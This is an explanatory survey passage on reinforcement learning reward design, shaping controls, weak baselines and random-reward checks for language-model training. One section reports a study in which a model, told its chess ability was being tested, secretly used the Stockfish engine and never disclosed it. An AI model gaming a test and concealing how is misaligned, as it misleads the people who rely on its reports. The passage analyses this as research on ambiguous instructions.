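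The search for a reward also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair. If a team tunes the reward with its own algorithm and then tests a rival on it, the rival is at a disadvantage. The same problem arises when researchers remove one component of their method to show that it matters, since performance may fall only because they tuned the reward with that component in place.

Knox and colleagues recommend writing the true reward and the shaping reward separately. A designer can tune the shaping reward freely, because it is part of the solution, but should change the true reward only after learning something new about what the task requires. Booth and colleagues similarly suggest defining one reward to state the problem and another as a setting of the learning algorithm. Evaluators can then measure every agent by the first reward, however much the designer tuned the second.

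### Rewards written by language models

When a language model designs the reward, the rewards tried are easier to count because a program runs the search. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the reward can use, then writes 16 reward functions. The system trains an agent on each one that runs, scores the agents by the task metric and keeps the best reward. GPT-4 then receives that reward with a *reward reflection*, a text listing how the task metric and each term of the reward changed during training, and uses them to write 16 new versions.

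Each search has five such rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, so the final reward was the best of up to 400 candidates. Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. When GPT-4 saw only the task metric, without the reflection, the average score on one set of tasks fell by 28.6%.

The human rewards came with the benchmarks, and nobody reported how many versions their designers had tried. So we can't tell from the 83% how GPT-4 would compare with a person who had 400 attempts. However, the benchmark developers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. Eureka also chose its rewards by the task metric that the researchers used for the final comparison. The comparison is good evidence for the claim about the task, but it doesn't show how well the rewards would work with another algorithm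 or robot.

A reward written in a single attempt is much less reliable. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles. The model wrote a single reward in one condition and could revise its reward up to three times after short training runs in another.

| Task | No shaping | One attempt | With revisions | Human design |
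|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The figures are success rates. In the last two tasks, agents did best with no shaping. In DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. When the researchers trained agents on this task using five of the model's rewards, with five random seeds each, the choice of reward accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success. Publishing only the best of several such rewards therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty.

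Wang and colleagues found two common failures. The first was "reward flooding", in which small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. With one reward that gave 0.02 for each step forward, the agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. The second was misreading the environment's code, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for actions. This problem disappeared from the rewards they tested once the prompt described the interface in full.

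Further experiments showed which information the revisions depended on. In the full version, the model received the success rate, the average reward, a fixed list of common mistakes, and automatic warnings, such as one for when the reward was high but the success rate was low.

| Feedback | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, list of mistakes and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Numbers and list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
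| Numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |

The differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. On KeyCorridor, most of the improvement came from the list, which the researchers had written. Anyone who claims that the model repaired its own reward should therefore mention that the researchers had told it what usually goes wrong.

Newer models needed less correction. Claude Opus 5, given the list and a full description of the interface from the start, reached 91.1% on DoorKey-8×8 and 84.2% on KeyCorridor in one attempt, and 99.9% on both after revisions. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 99.5% on DoorKey-8×8 in one attempt. Revision raised the average success rate in five of six comparisons across three models and two tasks. In the sixth, Claude Haiku 4.5 on KeyCorridor, the rate fell from 52.1% to 46.5%. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

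Feedback can also make a good reward worse. The program warns of reward hacking when an agent earns a high reward but rarely succeeds, which suits tasks that the agent either completes or doesn't. One task, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forwards, has no point of completion, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and gave the warning in every round. In response, the model deleted useful parts of the reward. After the same total amount of training, agents with the standard reward scored 882 and agents with the revised rewards scored 525.

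Two other recent papers try to give the language model more specific guidance. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) splits a task into short subtasks so that the model can write a simple reward for each. It criticises earlier systems for often needing human feedback or extensive search. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026), which concerns teams of agents, says that earlier systems give the model the results of training without identifying which incentive caused a failure. Its method measures which actions the reward favours and gives the model that information.

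### Treating the written reward as evidence

An alternative is to build an agent that treats its written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environment she had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes this approach. In its example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She has never thought about lava, so her reward has no penalty for it, and a robot that follows the reward literally will drive through any lava on its route.

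The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in training. In symbols,

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × U)

Here U is the expected return, under the true reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β is how good the agent assumes its designer is at choosing a reward. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to infer the probability of each possible true reward from the written one.

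Suppose the robot considers two candidates for the true reward that differ only in the penalty for lava, which is 0 in one and 100 in the other. The training map has no lava, so the behaviour there gets the same return under both. The designer's written reward is therefore no evidence for one over the other, and it doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava. If the robot plans cautiously, by giving weight to the worse possibilities, it goes round the lava. The written reward is still good evidence about dirt and grass, because both were on the training map.

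*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists what the agent must know for this calculation, including the rewards the designer could have chosen and the behaviour each would produce in training. The exact calculation is usually intractable because it involves solving a planning problem for every possible written reward, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations. One treats the behaviour that the written reward produces in training as a set of expert demonstrations, with a larger β corresponding to more demonstrations.

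Caution would also make the robot avoid a harmless new surface, for the same reason that it avoids lava. More seriously, the method corrects for what designers leave out, but assumes that their reward produces the behaviour they want in the environment they designed it for. In the harder Hungry Thirsty layout, P25's reward leads an agent to drink forever. If that layout were the training environment, inverse reward design would treat the drinking as evidence of what P25 wanted.

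Booth and colleagues still think their results support the approach, because many experts wrote rewards that were right in some layouts and wrong in others. They suggest extending the approach to account for systematic errors, such as forgetting that rewards accumulate.

### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

People often find it easier to say which of two behaviours is better than to score each one. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such judgements to test a reward without training an agent. A person ranks some example behaviours, and the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* measures how closely that ranking agrees with a ranking by return under the reward, using a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties.

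Their example uses the same rewards as the one above, with 10 for a car that arrives, 0 for one that stays parked and −50 for one that crashes. They add a fourth option, a car that arrives 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient if the behaviours in each pair start from the same states and there is no time limit.

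The researchers tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners, who chose the better of two Hungry Thirsty rewards. The practitioners were right 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. The ranking came from the task metric, not from a person, and the researchers didn't count the time needed to produce such a ranking.

Choosing between two finished rewards is much easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft on a pad. Agents trained on the resulting rewards succeeded 63% of the time when the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% of the time otherwise. With six people in one group and five in the other, both averages are very uncertain. The 20% could come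 from one person whose reward worked almost perfectly and four whose rewards failed. Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it. The researchers therefore then trained reward models directly on people's preferences.

The coefficient covers only the behaviours on the list. In the corridor, a person might rank walking to the goal above staying at the left-hand wall. The first corridor reward matches this ranking perfectly, with returns of 1.87 and 0, because the loop worth 5.41 isn't on the list. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing very different behaviours, for instance from agents partly trained on different rewards. This makes the list more likely to include a loophole, but a strong learner may still find one that nobody has seen.

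### What counts as "your own ability"

Instructions to a language model can also fail to match their author's intent. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra plays chess against a strong program. According to the prompt, the test measures "your ability to play chess" and only a win scores. The model used the chess engine Stockfish in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final answer.

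Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short note defining it as the model's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition didn't mention engines or forbid any tool. The model read it at the start of all five games, never used the engine and lost every time. In a shorter version, the prompt asked about "your own reasoning", and the model used the engine in one game out of ten.

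Hoang argues that the original prompt was ambiguous, since a model trained to use tools might count them as part of its ability. On this view, the first result doesn't show that the model knowingly broke a rule. When the prompt stated the limit clearly, the model usually kept to it, which is evidence against the idea that it will do anything to win. It remains unclear how the model interpreted the original wording, and the fact that it didn't mention the engine is some reason for suspicion.

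Hoang found the shorter wording by trial and error. He tried 41 prompts three times each, then tested the five most promising in ten new games each. The new games guard against picking a prompt that had just been lucky, but only for this model and task. Brendan Long objected in a comment that people who use an AI system for practical work need to know beforehand that it will do what they intended. Hoang could try one wording after another because he could easily see whether the model had used the engine.

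## Comparing the training run with simpler learners and other rewards

To find out how much an agent's success depended on the designer's help, researchers can repeat the training with a simpler learner or a different reward and compare the results on the task metric. An inventory of that help and a history of the reward record only what the agent received.

### Learning from random play

A *weak baseline* is a learning method so simple that few people would expect it to discover much. If it solves a task as quickly as the method being tested, success on that task is poor evidence of what the tested method can do.

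Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, designed a baseline of this kind called Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP. It judges an action by how well an agent does if it acts at random afterwards. GORP is meant for deterministic tasks, where the same actions from the same start always have the same result. It chooses the first action of its solution as follows:

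1. List every possible sequence of k actions.
2. Play each sequence from the start, then act at random until the episode ends. Do this m times per sequence and average the returns.
3. Keep the first action of the sequence with the highest average.

To choose the second action, GORP replays the first and repeats the procedure from there, and so on to the end of the episode.

Suppose k = 1 and the task is the original corridor of eleven cells, without shaping and with γ = 0.99. From cell 5, an agent that steps right and then tosses a coin for every later move gets an average return of 0.62. If it steps left first, the average is 0.52, so GORP steps right. From cell 0, the averages are 0.438 for right and 0.430 for left, and it takes thousands of random episodes to tell reliably which is higher.

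If an episode has T steps with A possible actions at each, GORP makes T choices. For each choice it tries Aᵏ sequences, m times each, in episodes of T steps. The total number of steps is therefore

T²Aᵏm = T²Aᴴ, where H = k + log(m) ÷ log(A)

The *effective horizon* is the smallest H with which GORP has at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. Like the reward horizon, it measures difficulty by an exponent. But random play can collect rewards far beyond the first k steps, so a late reward doesn't necessarily make the effective horizon long. Laidlaw and colleagues give three examples:

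| Reward | Effective horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 for a single correct sequence of T actions, 0 for any other | About T |
| 1 for each correct action | Short, and almost independent of T |
| 1 for each correct action, all delivered at the end | As short as in the previous row |

In the last example the reward arrives as late as in the first, but it gives partial credit. A random player who makes one more correct move gets a slightly higher return, and averaging the returns shows which move it was.

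The researchers then calculated exact values for 155 deterministic tasks made from Atari games, Procgen levels and small MiniGrid worlds. In 104 of them, an agent would act optimally by always taking the action that would have the highest expected return if every later action were random. They also gave PPO, a standard algorithm, five million steps to solve each task.

| Is it optimal to act on the random policy's values? | PPO solved the task | PPO did not |
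|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77% of the tasks where the actions that did best when followed by random play were also optimal, and 29% of the others. GORP found an optimal policy in fewer steps than DQN, another standard algorithm, in more than half of the 155 tasks. The rank correlation between the effective-horizon bound and PPO's training time was 0.81, slightly higher than the 0.77 between the training times of DQN and PPO.

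When PPO succeeds in a task that GORP solves easily, we learn little about PPO's ability to explore or plan. But GORP's success doesn't show that the designer gave the solution away. GORP also solves the corridor easily without shaping, because a wandering agent reaches the goal sooner from a nearer cell. Comparing GORP's results with and without the shaping reward is a better way to measure what the designer contributed.

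The 24 tasks in the top right of the table also need explaining. Values that identify the optimal action are of little use if they take too long to estimate. In one Procgen maze with nine actions and 100 steps, the random policy's values give the optimal action everywhere, but the bound on the effective horizon is 40.3. The same problem arises in a corridor where every step left sends the agent back to the start.

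The figure of 104 out of 155 is not an estimate for games in general. Episodes lasted 10 to 200 steps, and in most of the Atari tasks each action lasted half a second. The researchers left out tasks with more than 100 million states, and counted Pong and Breakout several times each, at different lengths. They also tried GORP on full-length deterministic versions of seven Atari games, where it beat both PPO and DQN in two games and one of them in three more.

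A weak baseline is most informative when it performs far worse than the method being tested, because a large gap is good evidence that the learning method contributed something. In a 15-second version of Pong, GORP needed more than 80 million steps, while PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the two deep networks learned once how to hit the ball and reused the skill in every round, whereas GORP had to work out each hit separately.

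### Predicting how much shaping helps

If the effective horizon measures how hard a task is, it should predict how much a shaping reward will speed up training. To test this, Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of their 33 grid worlds and compared the predicted change in training time with the actual change. The potentials were minus the distance to the goal (ignoring obstacles), the number of open doors, and the number of objects the agent had picked up at least once.

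| Prediction based on | PPO: correlation | PPO: typical error | DQN: correlation | DQN: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 0.48 | 2.4 times | 0.35 | 12 times |
| Effective planning window | 0.20 | 2.1 times | 0.70 | 12 times |
| Three bounds that ignore the reward | 0.00 | 1.3 times | 0.00 | 1.9 times |

The typical error is the median factor by which the predicted and actual changes differ, so an error of 1 would mean a perfect prediction. The *effective planning window* is the number of steps an agent must plan ahead if it ignores all later rewards.

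These figures don't fully support the paper's conclusion that the effective horizon accurately captures the effect of shaping. The correlation for PPO is moderate, and for DQN the older measure did twice as well. The bounds in the last row always predict no change, because they don't depend on the reward, yet they had the smallest typical error for both algorithms. So in at least half of the comparisons, shaping changed PPO's training time by at most a factor of about 1.3.

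The comparison includes only tasks that the algorithm solved both with and without shaping, so it doesn't show that shaping is usually unimportant. It leaves out every case in which shaping made the difference between success and failure, and the claim about learning is most in doubt in those cases.

### Memorised actions and linear controllers

GORP produces a list of actions and plays it without using any input from the screen. In a deterministic game, such a list can be a complete solution. Researchers tested DQN and several of its successors on Atari games that were deterministic apart from the start, which came from a set of 30. Marlos Machado and colleagues (2018) showed the danger of testing in deterministic games with a method called the Brute, which built up good action sequences by trial and error. It scored well in deterministic games and much worse when the researchers made the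 controls slightly unreliable.

Their remedy was *sticky actions*, where the game has a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues applied sticky actions to the same 155 tasks in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023). They also tested SQIRL, a version of GORP that can choose its actions based on the state it reaches. SQIRL trains a neural network to predict returns from any state, whereas GORP averages the returns of repeated episodes from one state.

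| Algorithm | Tasks solved with sticky actions |
|---|---|
| PPO | 96 |
| DQN | 76 |
| SQIRL | 69 |
| GORP | 26 |

Most of the fixed sequences stopped working, but in more than half of the tasks, an agent could still get at least 95% of the best possible return by acting on the random policy's values, which is the idea behind GORP. SQIRL succeeded in 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and in none that both failed. However, the researchers tuned k and m separately for every task, which is more tuning than a practical method would get.

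A simpler version of this control is to record a trained agent's actions in a successful episode, then replay them in a new episode regardless of what happens in the game. If the replay also succeeds, the test can't distinguish an agent that reacts to its surroundings from one that has memorised a list of actions. This shows a flaw in the test but doesn't prove that the agent memorised anything. If the replay fails, the agent's reactions probably matter, though it may still rely on a narrow routine.

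In robotics, *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) tests a similar baseline in simulation and on a real robot. The baseline moves each joint in a regular rhythm and ignores the robot's state. The paper suggests that earlier researchers may have overlooked this option because they believed that walking without feedback could not be stable.

Another baseline keeps the same feedback but uses a simpler policy. In a *linear policy*, each motor command is a weighted sum of the sensor readings. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained linear policies on six popular simulated walking and swimming tasks, along with slightly richer policies that first pass the readings through a fixed set of random sine waves. They compared the scores of both types with published scores for neural networks.

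| Task | Linear | Random sine waves | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| Cheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

Until then, many researchers had treated success on these tasks as a demonstration of what deep networks could do. Given the results in the table, that argument no longer holds, but the results don't show that the designers supplied the gait, since a learner still had to find the weights. The tasks were easy partly because every episode started from nearly the same position. When Rajeswaran and colleagues started some episodes with the walker lying on the ground, the linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but it walked less efficiently than the larger policies.

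Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, simplified the learning method as well. Their algorithm slightly changes all the weights of a linear policy in a random direction, runs an episode, then runs another with the opposite change. After trying many directions, it moves the weights towards the changes that earned more reward. With a few refinements, this method found linear policies for the simulated humanoid that scored over 11,500, the highest score published at the time.

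The search's success depended a good deal on luck. In 100 repetitions per task, it succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% of the time on Walker. Some of the humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) concludes that these benchmarks seem to have more to do with exploiting approximations in the simulator than with learning a reasonable way to walk.

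Simple learners also get help from their designers. Mania and colleagues tuned their algorithm's settings for each task and removed one term from the reward during training, for reasons explained below. Their method used the same observations, starting positions and episode endings as the neural networks. A simple learner's success can therefore show that a sophisticated one was unnecessary, but not how much the environment's design contributed.

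### Training again with a different reward

The obvious control for a shaping reward is to train the same agent on the task's own sparse reward. The comparison is fair only if both rewards get the same amount of tuning. If scores are normally distributed across settings of the algorithm, the best of 20 settings will on average score about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. A team that tries 20 settings with the shaping reward and only one with the sparse reward will probably find a large advantage for shaping, even if the two rewards are equally good.

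To prevent this, the team can set a limit on the number of training runs for each reward before tuning. It then tunes the learning rate, discount factor and amount of exploration separately for each reward, picks the best settings by the task metric, and retrains both agents with new random seeds. Runs used to revise the dense reward also count toward its limit. Otherwise, reward overfitting can look like a benefit of shaping.

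If the agent with the sparse reward does just as well, the shaping was unnecessary and the result strongly supports the claim about learning. If it reaches the same level more slowly, the shaping saved time. The researchers should report performance throughout training, because a comparison after a fixed number of steps can make an agent that learns slowly look like one that cannot learn the task.

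A reward with several terms needs a more detailed test, usually *ablation*, which means removing one term at a time and retraining the agent. Pleines and colleagues did this with their *Pokémon Red* reward.

Removing one reward term at a time can mislead, because two terms can give the agent the same information. Suppose the designer of the corridor gives 0.1 for each step right and −0.1 for each step left, and also adds potential-based shaping with V* as the potential. Each addition is enough to identify the correct action in every cell. If the designer removes only one, the agent learns about as fast as before, so testing only single removals would make both look unimportant.

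Removing all the shaping at once would expose the mistake. It also helps to add each term on its own to the task reward. The number of training runs needed to test every combination grows quickly. A reward with four optional terms has 16 versions, so using five random seeds for each would take 80 runs.

The designer can also fade the shaping out, much as Skinner stopped rewarding his pigeon for looking at the ball. Designers usually multiply the shaping reward by a weight that falls from 1 to 0 during training, then continue training on the task reward alone. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Trapit Bansal and colleagues (2017) used this method to train simulated humanoids to wrestle and play simple football. Early in training, the humanoids got a dense reward for basic skills such as walking. By the end, they were rewarded only for the result of the contest.

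Fading the bonus can repair a flawed reward. In the corridor with 0.1 for each step right and no penalty for a step left, looping stops being the best policy once the weight falls below about 0.2, because the bonus is then less than 0.0205. An agent that has been looping in front of the goal will soon find the better policy, but one that has been looping at the start may not, because it would first have to wander to the other end.

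If the agent still does the task after the shaping reward is removed, that supports the claim about the task but is no evidence for the claim about learning. An agent that followed step-by-step rewards to the goal has already learned the route by the time the shaping weight reaches 0, so the task reward only has to keep it from forgetting.

### When the agent without shaping fails

If the shaped agent succeeds and the sparse-reward agent fails, a critic may conclude that the shaping contained the solution. The designer can reply that the sparse-reward agent never reached the goal and so had nothing to learn from, which shows only that it explored badly.

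The training records can settle part of this dispute because they show how often the unshaped agent received any reward. In the corridor that needs twenty steps right in a row, for example, an agent that chose each step by coin toss would never receive a reward in about 62% of runs of a million steps. Runs without a reward can't show how the learning method responds to one. But if the agent reached the goal hundreds of times and still didn't improve, poor exploration isn't enough to explain the failure.

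A stronger answer is to help the unshaped agent explore without showing it the solution. Malegaonkar and colleagues did this in their invisible-path task by adding a bonus called E3B, which rewards observations unlike earlier ones in the same episode. The table gives success rates for their five networks with memory.

| Network | Goal reward only | With exploration bonus | With reward for progress along the path |
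|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14% | 18% | 31% |
| LSTM | 14% | 17% | 26% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% | 34% | 44% |
| RetNet | 16% | 56% | 75% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 63% | 67% |

The designer's reply is largely right for GatedDeltaNet, which the exploration bonus improved about nine-tenths as much as the progress reward did. For GRU and LSTM, the bonus produced only about a quarter of the progress reward's improvement, so poor exploration was not their only problem. Malegaonkar and colleagues argue that exploring more doesn't help an agent that can't retain what it finds, and that the progress reward directly trains the memory the task needs.

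RetNet and GatedDeltaNet failed completely under the penalty for steps off the path, but when the researchers added the same bonus, RetNet succeeded 55% of the time and GatedDeltaNet 58%. Both networks could therefore learn the task under that reward, and had failed because they stopped exploring.

However, an exploration bonus partly rewards progress on this grid, because moving along the path brings the agent to new squares. The bonus can also hurt performance. Adding it to the progress reward lowered RetNet's success rate from 75% to 61%. A careful team would therefore try more than one kind of bonus before deciding whether poor exploration caused a failure.

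Starting some episodes near the goal is another way to ensure that the agent receives rewards. This helps the agent more, because it relies on the designer knowing which states lie on the way to the goal. If the agent learns from those starts but not from the normal one, reaching the goal was the main difficulty.

### Rewards without information about the task

The controls above remove information from the reward. A more extreme control replaces the reward with one that contains no information about the task, to measure how much of the agent's ability remains. Any remaining ability must come from elsewhere, such as the environment.

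Suppose the agent in the corridor gets a reward of −0.1 for every step, whatever it does, and the episode ends at the goal. With γ = 0.99, an agent that never reaches the goal has a return of −10, and one that walks straight there has a return of −0.96. This constant reward is enough to teach the route because the designer has made the episode end in the right place. If the reward is +0.1 instead, the agent does best by avoiding the goal forever.

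A constant reward can also make up much of the score in the simulated humanoid task. The standard reward includes 5 points for every step on which the humanoid has not fallen, and a fall ends the episode. Mania and colleagues point out that a humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps gets 5,000 points, minus a small penalty for effort. Rajeswaran and colleagues had used 5,280 as their threshold for success on this task. They checked by eye that policies with such scores could do the task, which they couldn't have determined from the score alone.

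Subtracting 5,000 gives a better idea of how much each policy gained by moving. This leaves 1,440 of the linear policy's 6,440, 1,482 of the neural network's 6,482, and more than 6,500 for the best policies from random search. The bonus for staying upright can also prevent walking, since the first attempts to walk end in falls. Mania and colleagues found in early experiments that the search often settled on policies that stood still, so they removed the bonus during training but kept it when scoring the results.

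In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues reported a hidden version of the same bonus in imitation learning. In the methods they studied, a network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a step came from an expert's demonstration rather than the learner. The learner gets reward for steps that look like the expert's. One common formula for this reward is −log(1 − D), which is positive for every D between 0 and 1.

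If the discriminator has learned nothing and always gives D = 0.5, the learner gets 0.69 on every step. When episodes end if the robot falls, this is a constant reward for staying alive. A robot that keeps its balance may therefore seem to have learned to do so from the demonstrations, when it learned partly from the rule that falling ends the episode. Another common formula, log D, is always negative, so it encourages the learner to end the episode quickly, which helps if the episode ends when the task is finished but does harm if it ends when the robot falls.

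Kostrikov and colleagues corrected this by also learning a reward for the state after an episode ends, so that the sign of the formula no longer determines whether a long episode is better than a short one. A simpler way to check an imitation learner is to train the same agent on a constant positive reward without demonstrations. Only the imitation learner's improvement over this baseline is evidence that it used the demonstrations.

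Yuri Burda and colleagues (2018) tried to remove both the score and this hidden bonus in their *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, which covered 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They rewarded agents only for *curiosity*, measured as a network's error in predicting the consequences of each action. They also hid the ends of episodes from the learning algorithm, so that losing a life was just another event.

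The agents still scored points. One version did better than a random player in roughly three-quarters of the Atari games, and a curious agent got through 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* without any reward for progress. This is largely because of how people design games. A player who does well sees new scenes, while one who dies goes back to a familiar beginning, which is easy to predict and so gives a curious agent little reward. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes harder to predict as the score rises.

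The formula for a curiosity reward therefore contains no information about the task, but the reward can provide a lot of it in a game designed so that progress leads to novelty. If a shaped agent barely beats a curious one, little of its success is due to the shaping or to using the game's score as a training signal. However, beating a random player is a low standard, and a curious agent that scores a few points may be far from competent.

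A curious agent's failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may have been pursuing novelty instead of the goal. Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent change the channel at random. The agent could never learn to predict the next picture, so it kept earning reward by changing the channel. It took much longer to learn to reach the goal, even though the maze itself was no harder than before.

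## Random rewards as a control for language models

A language model learns a great deal before reinforcement learning begins, so the reward may contribute little to a higher test score afterwards. Researchers can check for this in games by using a constant reward. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to reward its answers at random.

### How a language model learns from checked answers

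*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a known result or code that must pass tests. The model is the policy, and each action adds a *token* (a word or part of a word) to the answer. The reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse, but a pre-trained model often gets some answers right from the start, so it receives some reward to learn from.

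A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, and GRPO gives each answer an *advantage* that compares its reward with the others in the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

GRPO then makes every token more likely in answers with a positive advantage and less likely in answers with a negative advantage. Suppose the question is 17 × 6 and the model writes four answers. The table shows what happens when the rewards come from a checker and when they come from a coin toss.

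| Answer | Reward from checker | Advantage | Reward from coin toss | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 1 | 1.73 | 0 | −1 |
| 96 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | 1 |
| 112 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| 107 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | 1 |

With the checker, the model becomes more likely to write the correct answer. If all four answers had the same reward, every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the question.

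With the coin, this update makes the correct answer less likely, but another set of tosses could make it more likely. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. They consider two training runs with the same random draws but different answer checkers. Training never uses the checker, so the two runs are identical at every step.

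Random rewards remove feedback about correctness, so any improvement must come from something else. The model still receives other information about the task from the questions, the instructions and its own answers.

### Large gains from a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this control on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model that many RLVR researchers used at the time. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems.

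| Answers that earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Answers picked by coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in a box, as the instructions asked | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss raised the score almost three-quarters as much as rewarding correct answers did. Rewarding 70%, 30% or 0.1% of answers at random also raised the score by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. When no answer earned a reward, the score stayed the same.

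Random rewards mostly had no effect on the Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. The researchers therefore advise testing any new training method on several families of models. They tested two published methods this way, both of which needed few or no correct answers, and found that both worked well on Qwen models but often failed on others.

Part of the explanation is a habit that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had before training. In 65% of its answers, it wrote Python code and, unable to run it, predicted the output. It got 60.9% of these answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

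To test whether this habit caused the gain, Shao and colleagues made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised its score by 15.0 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the scores of the Llama and OLMo models, whose code helped them little. When the researchers rewarded boxed answers only if they contained no Python, the gain from the format reward disappeared.

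Correct rewards also made the model use more code at first, but its use of code later declined as it got better at solving problems in ordinary language. The two kinds of training may reach similar scores in different ways, so the difference between 29.1 and 21.4 does not show that information about correctness was worth only 7.7 points.

### Doubts about the starting score

The measured gains also depend on how well the model could do before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several RLVR papers, including this one, with official or standardised evaluations of the same models. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper, gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score as 49.4% in the paper and 64.3% in the official or standardised evaluation.

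If 64.3% is the fairer starting point, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards from 29.1 to 14.2. These figures are approximate because the evaluations used different prompts, but they suggest that much of the original gain came from learning to cope with the test's prompt. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came to a similar conclusion in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. The model did much better without the standard chat template, which it had not seen in pre-training, and most of its apparent gain only brought it up to the level it reached without the template.

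The format of the answer can have the same effect when the rewards are correct. In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained several models on school maths problems and scored the same answers with a strict program and a lenient one. The strict program accepted a number only after four hash marks, as the prompt requested. The lenient program used the last number in the answer if no number followed hash marks.

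| Model | Strict score before | Strict score after | Change in lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.1% | 75.4% | +4.6 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.7% | 91.6% | −0.2 points |
| OLMo-2 7B | 65.6% | 85.4% | +4.1 points |

The strict score makes it seem that the smallest model learned school maths during training, but by the lenient score it could already do most of what it did afterwards and had mainly learned where to write the number. Judging what the reward taught a model in RLVR therefore first requires the starting model's score, measured with its best prompt and lenient scoring.

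### Clipping and confidence

Shao and colleagues attribute the remaining effect of random rewards to *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. Training often updates the model several times on the same batch. Once a token has become more than 20% more likely than it was when the model wrote the answers, further positive advantages for that token have no effect, but negative ones still do. Once a token has become more than 20% less likely, the reverse applies.

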